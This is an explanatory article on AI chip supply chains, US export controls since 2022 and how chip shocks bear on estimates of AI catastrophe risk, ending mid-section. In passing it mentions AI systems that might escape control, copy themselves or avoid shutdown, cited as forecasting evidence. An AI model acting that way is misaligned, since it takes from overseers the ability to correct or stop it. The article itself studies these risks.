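# Chip supply shocks and export controls as evidence about AI catastrophe risk

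## AI chips, their supply chain and the US export controls

AI chips are processors specialised for the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence. They supply most of the computing power, or compute, that developers use to train and run AI systems. Very few firms can make the best ones, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted who may buy them. A chip shock is a sudden change in the supply of AI chips or in who may have them. A shortage, an accident, a war or a law may cause one. The laws are mostly export controls, which are government rules that require a licence to send listed goods abroad or give access to them there.

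Chip shocks matter to the study of AI catastrophe (human extinction, permanent loss of control to AI systems, or a disaster of similar scale) because compute largely determines who can work at the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems of the day and the few developers able to build them. People disagree about whether a chip shock only changes when AI becomes dangerous or is also evidence of how dangerous it will be. Much of that disagreement depends on facts about who makes what, how quickly, and for whom.

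### What an AI chip does

A large AI model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called its weights. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies the input by those weights, adds up the products, and repeats this through many layers. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built to draw images for games. They suit AI because they do thousands of small calculations at the same time. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that the basic step is the multiply–accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. In 2017 Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, introduced circuits that each perform 64 such steps in one tick of the chip's clock, and later versions do more.

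Training starts with useless weights. The chips repeatedly run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired one, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. One chip is far too slow for this, so developers link thousands of them. The chips must keep exchanging partial results, so the speed of the links matters as well as the speed of the chips. Running a finished model, called inference, does not change the weights. But the chip has to read them from memory again for each new piece of text, so memory speed is often the limit. A chip can therefore be poor for training and very good for inference, and Nvidia has made use of this.

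Memory has also improved more slowly than computing speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI, doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and speed of the chips' memory took well over three years to double.

### From design to data centre

Chips designed by Nvidia provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and chips designed by Google and Amazon provide most of the rest, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of data from the research group Epoch AI. Google designs chips mainly for its own use, and Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google held more computing capacity than any other company.

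Chip designers send their plans to a factory, or fab, which uses light to print the circuits onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns require machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a company in the Netherlands, makes them. These machines cost over $100 million each, and only a handful of chipmakers own any, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025).

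The fab makes the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, which makes most of its chips in Taiwan, accounts for about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. The die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. The three firms that make HBM are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins the die and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. The finished chips go into servers in data centres. Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

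Production takes months even when there is no wait for machines. Epoch AI estimates that the logic die is made roughly 16 weeks before a chip ships and packaged roughly eight weeks before. An order placed today, or a fab that stops today, therefore affects chip deliveries about four months later.

The main bottleneck in AI chip production has changed from year to year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that it was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, then memory, which has remained short into 2026. Logic was less of a problem because most of it goes into other products, such as phones and personal computers. In 2025 the four big US designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic dies, compared with over 90% of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. AI companies can therefore outbid phone makers when logic runs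 short, but they have almost nobody left to outbid when HBM does. This is reflected in memory's share of an AI chip's component costs, which rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025, by Epoch AI's figures.

New capacity is slow to arrive mainly because fabs are slow to build. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in April 2026 that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, with "no shortcuts" (SemiWiki, a trade site). TSMC's own schedule fits that estimate. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* lists three new fabs for the company's 3-nanometre process (smaller numbers mean newer processes), with volume production due to start in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona later that year and in Japan in 2028. Quartz (2026) reported that Wei has also complained of slow environmental permits and too few skilled builders in the United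 States. Packaging lines can be built much faster. By the industry estimates that Epoch AI uses, TSMC's packaging capacity grew roughly fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, which is why the packaging bottleneck eased within about a year.

### Four causes of a chip shock

Demand can grow faster than supply even when nothing disrupts production. The number of chips usually keeps rising, but more slowly than buyers want. Prices go up and the chips go to whoever has the most money or the earliest contracts, which favours the companies that already lead.

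Accidents and natural disasters, such as fab fires, storms and power failures, reduce chipmaking capacity without warning. The damage is usually local and takes weeks or months to repair, but there are so few leading-edge fabs that a single event could cause a large loss of capacity.

War could affect the chip supply slightly or severely. According to VectorShift's summary of TSMC's earnings call, the company warned in April 2026 that the situation in the Middle East might raise the price of some chemicals and gases. A conflict over Taiwan could stop most of the world's production of advanced logic dies at once.

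Law differs from the other three because it can single out particular buyers. A shortage or an earthquake affects all buyers, whereas an export control cuts off one country's companies and at first leaves the number of chips unchanged. Other buyers then take the supply those companies can no longer buy. Within a year of the United States barring sales of HBM to China in December 2024, American chip designers were taking nearly all of the world's supply, though Epoch AI attributes this as much to their own surging demand as to the loss of Chinese customers. China has also restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare-earth magnets, which manufacturers elsewhere need. In July 2025, after China agreed to resume licensing the magnets for US firms, the United States dropped its new licence requirement on chip-design software, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls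 and China* (2025).

Real shocks mix these causes, and the shortage of 2020–2022 is the standard example. Demand for chips was already growing when the pandemic pushed it up sharply, and then factory fires, winter storms, energy shortages and COVID-19 closures cut supply. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*, based on answers from more than 150 companies, reported that demand for the chips in question was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019. Fabs had been running at over 90% of capacity since the spring of 2020, so they had little room to increase output. The typical buyer's stock of the scarcest chips fell from 40 days' worth to less than five, so a plant closure of two or three weeks could shut a factory on another continent. The department also reported that carmakers built nearly 8 million fewer cars in 2021 than expected,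 and that some analysts put the lost revenue above $210 billion. Congress responded with the CHIPS Act of 2022, which set aside more than $50 billion for the domestic industry over six years, according to the GAO, Congress's auditor.

This episode is good evidence of how little spare capacity chipmaking has and how long relief takes to arrive, but it is a poor guide to what happens to AI when AI chips run short. The scarce parts were mostly old designs, such as microcontrollers made on 40-to-250-nanometre processes, while AI chips are made on 3-to-5-nanometre processes.

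### The US controls from October 2022 to May 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the US export controls on chips. They can apply to chips made in Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule, which can require a US licence for goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. BIS applied that rule to the Chinese technology company Huawei in 2020. Its measures mostly named particular firms until the rules of 7 October 2022, which covered a whole class of technology for all of China.

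The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) describes two sets of controls. The first required a licence to sell China the most powerful computing chips, or anything destined for a supercomputer there. The second restricted China's ability to make such chips itself. It covered chipmaking tools, shipments to Chinese fabs that produced logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below (with parallel limits for memory), and the work of American citizens and companies at those fabs. BIS would deny licences for Chinese-owned fabs by default. The reasons it gave for the controls were weapons of mass destruction, military planning and surveillance. It did not mention loss of control over AI, which matters to anyone reading these rules as a government's response to catastrophe risk.

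To decide which chips are too powerful, BIS uses a performance threshold. It computes a score, total processing performance (TPP), from the chip's specifications:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply–accumulates per second) × (length of the numbers in bits)

The formula includes the 2 because a multiply–accumulate is two operations. The last factor, the bit length, stops a designer from gaining anything by switching to shorter numbers. A chip that manages 150 trillion multiply–accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800 at either length. If the scores differ, the highest one counts. Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if it both scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

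Nvidia's best chips, the A100 and the H100, met both. So Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China, which used basically the same silicon but had the link slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. These chips were legal and still powerful enough that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

BIS closed that gap a year later. On 17 October 2023, in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), it dropped the link speed test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip. It also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by die area. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that this was meant to stop buyers from matching one restricted chip with a larger number of small ones. For example, a die of 800 square millimetres with a TPP of 4,800 has a density of 6. If it were cut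 into three, each piece would have a TPP of only 1,600 but still have a density of 6. In the version of the rule that Del Sozzo and colleagues set out, a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more puts a chip in the strictest category, so all three pieces would need a licence. The 2023 package also extended the chip controls to other countries under a US arms embargo and to the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, and it restricted more chipmaking tools.

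Nvidia designed a chip to comply with this rule too. The H20 has fewer computing cores, which gives it a low score, but it has fast HBM, and the thresholds for processors did not cover memory. The chip is therefore unimpressive for training but well suited to inference.

Del Sozzo and colleagues measured how much the tightening mattered per chip. The best Nvidia chip on sale in the United States, the B300, has 3.54 times the TPP of the best chip that the 2022 criteria would have allowed, and 23.6 times that of the H20. These ratios should not be used as estimates of the compute gap, the ratio of the total compute available to US developers to that available to Chinese developers, because a buyer of weaker chips can buy more of them. They do illustrate how a fixed threshold becomes more restrictive every year without any change in the law, as the chips above it improve.

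On 2 December 2024 BIS extended the country-wide controls to HBM and more kinds of chipmaking equipment, two of the eight changes listed in CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. Chinese buyers seem to have hurried to buy HBM. According to Epoch AI's data, Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks that month, worth about $1.4 billion.

The most ambitious rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, came in the last week of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented it in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). It would have governed the flow of AI chips to the entire world. The United States and 18 partner countries could buy freely, while China, Russia and other states under embargo could expect refusal. Most other countries would each have had an allocation of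 compute, and BIS would have refused further applications once a country had used it up. Large cloud companies could get a general authorisation to build abroad if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries and no more than 7% in any other single country. The rule also restricted the export of model weights for the first time, for closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

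Almost none of the AI Diffusion Rule applied, because the Trump administration withdrew it on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The administration called the rule a burden on innovation and an insult to dozens of friendly countries. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security told enforcement officers not to enforce it and promised a replacement. The withdrawal also removed the planned limits on Chinese companies' use of data centres in other countries.

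Since then, the US has both tightened and loosened its controls. In spring 2025 the government required a licence to export the H20, and by August it was approving sales in exchange for 15% of the proceeds. In December 2025 it opened the way for sales of the much more powerful H200, for a 25% fee. In June 2026 it ordered a leading AI developer to get licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models, and the company then switched both off worldwide (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*).

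### Why controls on tools act more slowly

A chip ban takes effect with the next shipment, but chips already in the country keep working, and buyers who see a ban coming will have stocked up. At the pace Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, though, the speed of the best chip doubles about every year and a half, so a country that cannot buy new chips soon falls behind. A single licence decision can also restart deliveries quickly, as with the H20.

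A ban on chipmaking tools doesn't reduce this year's supply of chips, because existing fabs keep their machines and keep producing. It removes the output of fabs that would have opened later, and by Wei's figures a new fab needs three to five years to reach full production. This also explains why the October 2022 rules restricted tools on the day of the announcement and chips two weeks later. Companies complained about the haste. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key tools. Chips bought during such a delay would be obsolete in a few years, but the tools could keep making chips for much longer.

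The longest test of export controls so far is the block on EUV machines. Under American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China. The sale, to China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, would have gone through in 2019. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* judges that the block should in principle keep China from making chips at 2 and 3 nanometres. In 2025, the US commerce secretary told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year. China had reportedly imported roughly one million downgraded Nvidia chips legally the year before. The secretary had a policy to defend, and nobody can know how many machines SMIC would have bought or how well it would have used them. Still, the gap between the two figures is wide enough that even a fairly large error would not close it.

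The tool controls also never completely stopped sales to China. The Congressional Research Service found that US exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024, not counting American sales through third countries. Within weeks, the October 2022 chip controls changed what Chinese companies could buy. The tool controls issued with them take three to five years to have their full effect, which should therefore come between late 2025 and late 2027.

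## How a change in chip supply can be evidence about risk

The probability of an AI catastrophe depends on when dangerous AI arrives and on what the world is like at that time. The arrival date is when AI first becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The conditions at arrival include who the leading developers are, what rules governments have in place, and how much race pressure there is, meaning the incentive to cut safety work for fear that a rival gets there first. A standard rule of probability combines the two:

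P(catastrophe) = Σ P(date) × P(conditions | date) × P(catastrophe | date, conditions)

The vertical bar means "given", and Σ means adding up the products for all combinations of date and conditions. Each product is the chance of one combination times the risk if that combination occurs.

People who say that a chip shock "only moves dates" think it changes the first factor in this sum, P(date), but not the other two. Total risk can still change on their view, because the shock shifts probability between dates with different levels of risk.

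### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose AI has a 60% chance of arriving early and otherwise arrives late. The risk of catastrophe is 24% if it arrives in a tight race and 8% if it arrives in a relaxed one. If AI arrives early, the chance of a tight race is 75%, so the overall risk is 0.75 × 24% + 0.25 × 8% = 20%. If it arrives late, the chance of a tight race is only 25%, and the same calculation gives 12%.

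Then a chip shock cuts the chance of early arrival to 40%. If the shock has no other effect, total risk falls by 1.6 percentage points. But suppose it also sets governments against each other, so that a late arrival now has a 62.5% chance of a tight race. Late-arrival risk rises to 18%, and total risk is higher than before the shock.

| | Early arrival | Late arrival | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
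| Before the shock | 60% × 20% | 40% × 12% | 16.8% |
| Shock moves dates only | 40% × 20% | 60% × 12% | 15.2% |
| Shock moves dates and tightens the race | 40% × 20% | 60% × 18% | 18.8% |

The break-even point is a late-arrival risk of about 14.7%, so an increase of less than three points in that risk is enough to cancel the whole benefit of moving a fifth of the probability from early to late arrival. Such a small increase is enough because the delay lowers risk only for the fifth of the probability that moved, and only by the difference between early and late risk, which is eight points here. The harm from a tighter race applies to every late arrival, including those that would have been late anyway.

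Few forecasters publish estimates split up in this way, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, comes close in his interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). He thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI under current race conditions. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% under his preferred plan, a verified deal between the United States and China to slow down. He and his co-authors give such a deal a 5–20% chance of happening. The two risk figures are at least 35 points apart, though they measure slightly different outcomes. The plan would also postpone superintelligence (AI far better than humans at every cognitive task) until about 2040, so the difference includes the effect of the later date as well as calmer conditions.

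Kokotajlo does not think delay is good in itself. He points out that the world's stock of compute keeps growing during a pause, so if a deal broke down, the two countries would race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before, and AI would improve even faster. His plan therefore includes ways to destroy the data centres built after the deal. This worry applies less to an accident at a fab, which delays AI by preventing compute from being made.

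A shortage could even improve the conditions under which superhuman AI arrives. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* lists compute shortages among the things that might lengthen the gap between human-level and superhuman AI. The length of that gap matters a great deal if people hope to use human-level AI to make its successors safe. Kokotajlo thinks a few months of such work would probably not be enough, but a few years might be, provided the AI researchers doing it were trustworthy. A shortage that began after human-level AI arrived would not change when it arrived, but would give people more time to prepare for superhuman AI.

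### Effects and evidence

In the worked example, the shock changed the risk itself. A shock can also leave the risk unchanged and change only what an observer knows about it. The two are easy to confuse because both change the observer's estimate of P(catastrophe).

A large earthquake in Taiwan that stopped the fabs there might have an enormous effect on chip supply, but it would reveal almost nothing about governments, since an earthquake is equally likely whether they are competent or not. Their response to it could reveal a good deal. If they agreed on how to share the remaining chips, that would be some evidence that they could agree on other issues involving compute. The shortage of 2020–2022 produced evidence of this kind, but it is of limited use here because Congress responded by subsidizing chipmakers, which doesn't show that it can restrict chips.

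A law, by contrast, is chosen, so it is evidence of what its makers believed and, once it has been in force for a while, of what they were able to do. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) quotes the historian Chris Miller, who says "the real cause" of the October 2022 export controls was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Officials had noticed the scaling laws, the finding that language models improve predictably with more data, parameters and computing time, so they targeted China's supply of AI chips.

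If Miller is right, the controls are good evidence that senior American officials already thought in 2022 that compute was decisive for AI. They are much weaker evidence that those officials feared a catastrophe. An event supports one explanation over another only to the extent that it was more likely under that explanation, and a government that cared only about military rivalry with China would have had the same reason to issue these rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security also did not include loss of control over AI among its public reasons for them.

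An event can also raise the risk of catastrophe while providing evidence that the risk is lower, or the reverse. If a strict export control holds up well for years, that is encouraging evidence that governments can control compute, but the control may also have made the two countries more hostile and the race between them tighter. The effect and the evidence can also come at different times. Smuggled chips add to the buyer's compute as soon as they are switched on, but they become evidence only when someone discovers them, and the discovery by itself doesn't make the world more dangerous.

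Someone deciding whether to impose an export control needs to know its effects, but someone estimating the risk from AI also needs to consider what can be inferred from the control about that risk.

### What a leak does to the estimate

Bayes' rule gives the size of an update. In odds form, the odds of one hypothesis against another after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

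Suppose an observer gives even odds, 1:1, that compute governance can work, meaning that rules on chips and data centres can be used to track, limit or steer AI development. Then she learns that controlled chips have leaked to prohibited buyers. She thinks the probability of a leak on that scale is, say, 40% if compute governance can work and 80% if it cannot. The likelihood ratio is 1:2, so her new odds are 1:2, which is a one-in-three chance that compute governance can work.

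How much this changes her estimate of catastrophe depends on how much governance matters. Suppose the risk is 10% if compute can be governed and 22% if it cannot (these figures are also invented). The news then raises her estimate from 16% to 18%. The chance of workable governance fell by 17 points, but the risk estimate rose by only two, because even certainty that governance fails would have raised it by only six.

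If she had instead learned that nothing on that scale had leaked, her risk estimate would have fallen to 13% under the same assumptions. No leak has a 60% chance if compute can be governed and a 20% chance if it cannot, so the odds that it can be governed would be 3:1. Before she learns whether there was a leak, she gives one a 60% probability. The probability-weighted average of her two possible estimates is therefore 0.6 × 18% + 0.4 × 13% = 16%, and this average always equals the starting estimate. Anyone who would raise their estimate after a leak therefore has to lower it after learning there was none, and the less likely outcome has to change it more.

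The likelihood ratio is hard to estimate. Some chips have leaked past the American controls, but that fact alone is almost useless as evidence, because every embargo on something valuable leaks a little and an observer should have expected it under both hypotheses. A leak is informative only if its size is hard to reconcile with one of them. Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the pieces of evidence are independent. A second, unrelated leak of the same strength would take the odds to 1:4, or a 20% chance that compute can be governed, but ten news stories about one smuggling ring count as roughly one leak.

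A more basic worry is that "compute can be governed" combines several hypotheses. It could mean that a country can block sales to a rival, that it can get its own companies to accept a limit, or that two rivals can be brought to accept the same limit. A leak from an export control bears most directly on the first. Under a treaty between willing parties, the buyer's government would help find smugglers, whereas under an export control it may have good reason to ignore them. An observer who mainly cares about treaties should therefore use a likelihood ratio closer to 1:1.

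### Why early dates and high risk go together

The worked example assumed that AI is riskier if it arrives early than if it arrives late. Many people who expect AI soon also think it will be very dangerous. This correlation does not show that an early arrival causes danger, though it makes the assumption look natural. On the common-cause view, the same background beliefs lead people to both conclusions.

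The background belief may be reasonable. Someone might think that today's method, training ever larger networks that nobody fully understands, will be enough to reach superhuman AI. This implies that such AI will come soon, because the method already exists, and that it will be hard to make safe, because its makers will not understand it. Someone else might think that AI needs several more scientific breakthroughs, which implies a later date and suggests that people will understand the result better. These two forecasters disagree about dates and risk because they disagree about method.

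The link could also be a bias. In *Against a General Factor of Doom*, Heninger (2022) discussed a survey of climate experts. Those who expected severe damage and had little faith in efforts to cut emissions were more opposed than their colleagues to deliberately cooling the planet, which seems backwards. Heninger guessed that each expert answered the specific questions from an overall feeling of doom, and he suspected something similar in AI safety. He listed nine questions, including how soon AI arrives, how hard it is to teach an AI human values, and how hard it is to design and enforce good governance. He argued that it would be surprising if the true answers all leaned the same way. A pessimistic answer to one question might even make a pessimistic answer to another less likely. For example, he cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who seems to think that an early arrival makes a sudden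 jump in capability less likely.

Heninger said he had no good evidence for this, and answers to the few pairs of questions he checked in a large survey of machine-learning researchers did not look correlated. Later evidence is more favourable to him. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, thought catastrophic risks were overstated, and believed humans could always switch off a misbehaving system, while the other saw AI as an agent that might escape control. Forty-two per cent of the sample agreed that artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, is "too far away to be worth worrying about", and agreement with that statement correlated strongly with other beliefs about AI. Participants'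 opinions hardly changed after Field gave them an essay or article on AI to read.

The survey is small, and only about one in ten of those invited replied. The wording is a bigger problem here, because a person who finds AI harmless has a reason to agree that it is not worth worrying about, whenever they expect advanced AI to arrive. The wording itself therefore produces some of the correlation with risk. Field's other question about timing asked when people wanted advanced AI built, not when they expected it. His results show clearly that people's beliefs about AI are correlated with one another, but less clearly that expected dates are among those correlated beliefs.

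The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of structured argument in 2023 between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent track records. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. But both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, so disagreement about whether powerful AI is coming this century explains almost none of the gap in their risk estimates.

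The groups did disagree about when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future. The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The study found different starting points behind these dates. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried group began from what usually happens to other species when a more intelligent one arrives. Each starting point leads to both a date and a level of risk, as one would expect on the common-cause view. The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it cannot show how common this pattern is among experts generally.

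An outside shock to chip supply breaks the usual link between later AI and lower risk. A flight delayed by a storm tends to be rough, but one delayed because the crew overslept is no rougher than usual. Similarly, people who expect AI to arrive late for scientific reasons may have good grounds for calm. A fire at a chip factory doesn't provide those grounds, because it delays AI without making the method any better understood.

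This changes the worked example. The table applies the lower risk of a late arrival, 12% instead of 20%, to the fifth of the probability that moved from early to late. That is correct if time itself reduces the danger, for instance by giving safety researchers longer to work or parliaments longer to legislate. If early and late arrivals differ in risk only because of a common cause, the delayed arrivals keep their 20% risk and the total stays at 16.8%. The average risk of a late arrival then rises to 14.7%, which is again the break-even figure, although nothing has become more dangerous. The truth is probably somewhere between these two cases. Those who think a delay helps therefore need to explain what people would do with the extra time, because the lower risk estimates of forecasters with long timelines are not enough to show that it helps.

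A chip shock is easiest to interpret when its cause has nothing to do with AI, as with an earthquake or a fab fire. A shortage that occurs because AI companies are buying chips faster than manufacturers can make them is a symptom of rapid progress, so an observer who hears of it may have reason to expect powerful AI sooner. Export controls also have a cause related to AI, if Miller is right that a belief about AI progress produced them. A government that expects powerful AI soon is more likely both to restrict chips and to race, so strict controls and close races would tend to occur together even if neither caused the other.

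Heninger's bias also distorts how people interpret chip news. An observer who answers every question from a general sense of doom can read any chip news as bad. If the controls hold, she can say they are provoking China, and if they leak, she can say nobody can govern compute. Each reading may be defensible alone, and a control's effect on risk can differ from what it reveals about risk. But she knew in advance that the controls would either hold or leak. If both outcomes raise her estimate of risk, it was too low before the news, and she should have raised it then.

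### Why the same news moves people by different amounts

If a leak in export controls is twice as likely when compute cannot be governed as when it can, observers who update on that leak by the same rule will still differ in how confident they are that compute can be governed. An undecided observer falls from 50% to 33%, one who started at 90% falls only to 82%, and one who started at 10% falls to about 5%.

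The differences can be larger with catastrophe estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and would move to 3.4% if a certain event happened. This implies that the event is about three and a half times as likely in worlds that end in catastrophe as in worlds that don't. Evidence of the same strength would move a worried forecaster from 25% to about 54%. The sceptic may still consider the risk minor, even though her estimate has more than tripled.

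News about chip supply is unlikely to settle such disputes. The institute's participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. A change in chip supply is less directly connected to catastrophe than those abilities are, so it should normally close less of the gap.

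People's views on selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China depend heavily on what they already believed about AI. The Trump administration cleared the sales in December 2025, and later limited the volume to 50% of what American customers buy and required checks on who the buyers were. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, was appalled by the clearance. In January 2026, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) argued in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that AI strategy depends on three questions: whether progress will accelerate toward superintelligence or level off, whether breakthroughs will be easy to copy, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. They wanted controls on every layer of the chip supply chain if superintelligence is within reach and hard to copy, and China is racing.

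A Brookings article in February 2026 applied the same reasoning but judged progress differently. It argued that AI scaling seemed to have "hit a wall", with modest gains on benchmarks and rival language models that customers could hardly tell apart. It also pointed to GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that relied entirely on Chinese chips and had coding abilities similar to those of American systems. On this view, if superintelligence was not imminent, the controls protected very little while shutting American firms out of the top end of the world's largest chip market, so loosening them was reasonable.

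This conditional argument is sound enough, as the sum over dates shows. Suppose that loosening export controls adds six percentage points to the risk of catastrophe if advanced AI arrives early, because China gets closer and the race tightens. For someone who gives early arrival a 5% chance, total risk rises by 0.3 points, which a large export market might well seem to outweigh. For someone who gives it a 60% chance, total risk rises by 3.6 points. These two people can agree completely about chips, China and races and still differ by a factor of twelve on how much the decision matters. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* credited the controls with helping to give American companies a seven-month lead, and warned that new sales under the same loosening could advance China's domestic AI computing power by two to three years in 2026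 alone.

The premise that AI progress had plateaued did not last. Five weeks after the Brookings article, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI that a leading developer would rather keep than all its human software engineers. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected that in 2027 a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. These are forecasts from people who have long expected rapid progress, but measurements also count against the claim that scaling had hit a wall. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that since early 2026 OpenAI's base models had been getting better at predicting unseen code about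 seven times faster than from 2022 through 2025.

So by its own logic, the Brookings case for loosening the controls now counts against loosening them, unless they were doing too little to be worth keeping anyway. That depends on how well China can manage with its own chips, and faster progress in America does not rule it out. It also does not follow that tighter controls would make a catastrophe less likely, because Brookings and Sullivan were arguing about American advantage, and a policy can protect a country's lead while making the race more dangerous for everyone.

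The loosening is also evidence about the government that did it, though its interpretation again depends on what one thinks officials believed. If they expected a plateau, selling the H200 was consistent with taking superintelligence seriously, and is little evidence of whether they could keep controls in place when it mattered. If they thought superintelligence was close and sold the chips anyway, the sale suggests that commercial pressure can override a rule even when the stakes are highest. The decision alone doesn't show which explanation is right. A better test is what officials do once they can see that there was no plateau, because a government that had relaxed its controls for the reason Brookings gave would now have a reason to tighten them.

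## The view that chip shocks only move dates

Suppose a fire closes one of TSMC's fabs for six months. The fire doesn't change how hard alignment is, meaning the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The frontier companies still have their staff, data centres and existing chips. Nearly all of them depend on TSMC for new chips, so the delay should not change which companies are ahead. If so, the fire changes only P(date).

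Supply also tends to recover, which limits how far the date moves. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that pace, losing a month of chip deliveries puts capacity one month behind schedule. If the fabs then produce as planned, the missing chips make up a shrinking share of the total. The delay falls to about two weeks after seven months and about one week after fourteen. This assumes the accident doesn't also delay the construction of new fabs.

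### The April 2024 earthquake

On 3 April 2024 a magnitude 7.2 earthquake, the largest in Taiwan for 25 years, interrupted production at TSMC. Two weeks later, TSMC's *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024) reported that more than 70% of the tools in the company's fabs were running again within 10 hours, and all of them by the end of the third day. The fabs kept their power and had no structural damage, and the EUV machines were unharmed. TSMC had to scrap some of the wafers in process, but expected to make up most of the lost production within the quarter. It put the loss at NT$3 billion, or about $92 million according to Reuters' *TSMC estimates losses of $92.4 million due to Taiwan earthquake* (2024).

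TSMC expected revenue of $19.6–20.4 billion for that quarter and reported $20.82 billion (TSMC, 2024). It had already allowed for the earthquake in its forecast, so the earthquake may still have reduced sales. But TSMC also kept its full-year forecast, and its AI business grew faster than expected. In April it had predicted that revenue from AI processors for servers would more than double in 2024, and TrendForce later reported that revenue from AI accelerators had tripled.

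This is good evidence that chipmaking can recover quickly from an accident, but it hardly tests the rest of the view. A three-day stoppage could have moved the arrival date by only a few days, so it didn't show whether a long delay would change the ranking of the leading developers or set governments against each other. The shaking was also much weaker at the fabs than at its source. TSMC warns in its annual report that a prolonged disruption could reduce its capacity and cause it to lose important customers. It lost more money, NT$5.3 billion, in the earthquakes of January 2025.

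### Chip production and export controls

Buyers and sellers would still adapt to a larger loss. TSMC responded to strong demand and tight supply by raising its investment budget for the year to $60–64 billion and promising another $100 billion for Arizona (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). New fabs take years, but TSMC was also converting tools from its 5-nanometre process to make 3-nanometre chips, which adds capacity sooner.

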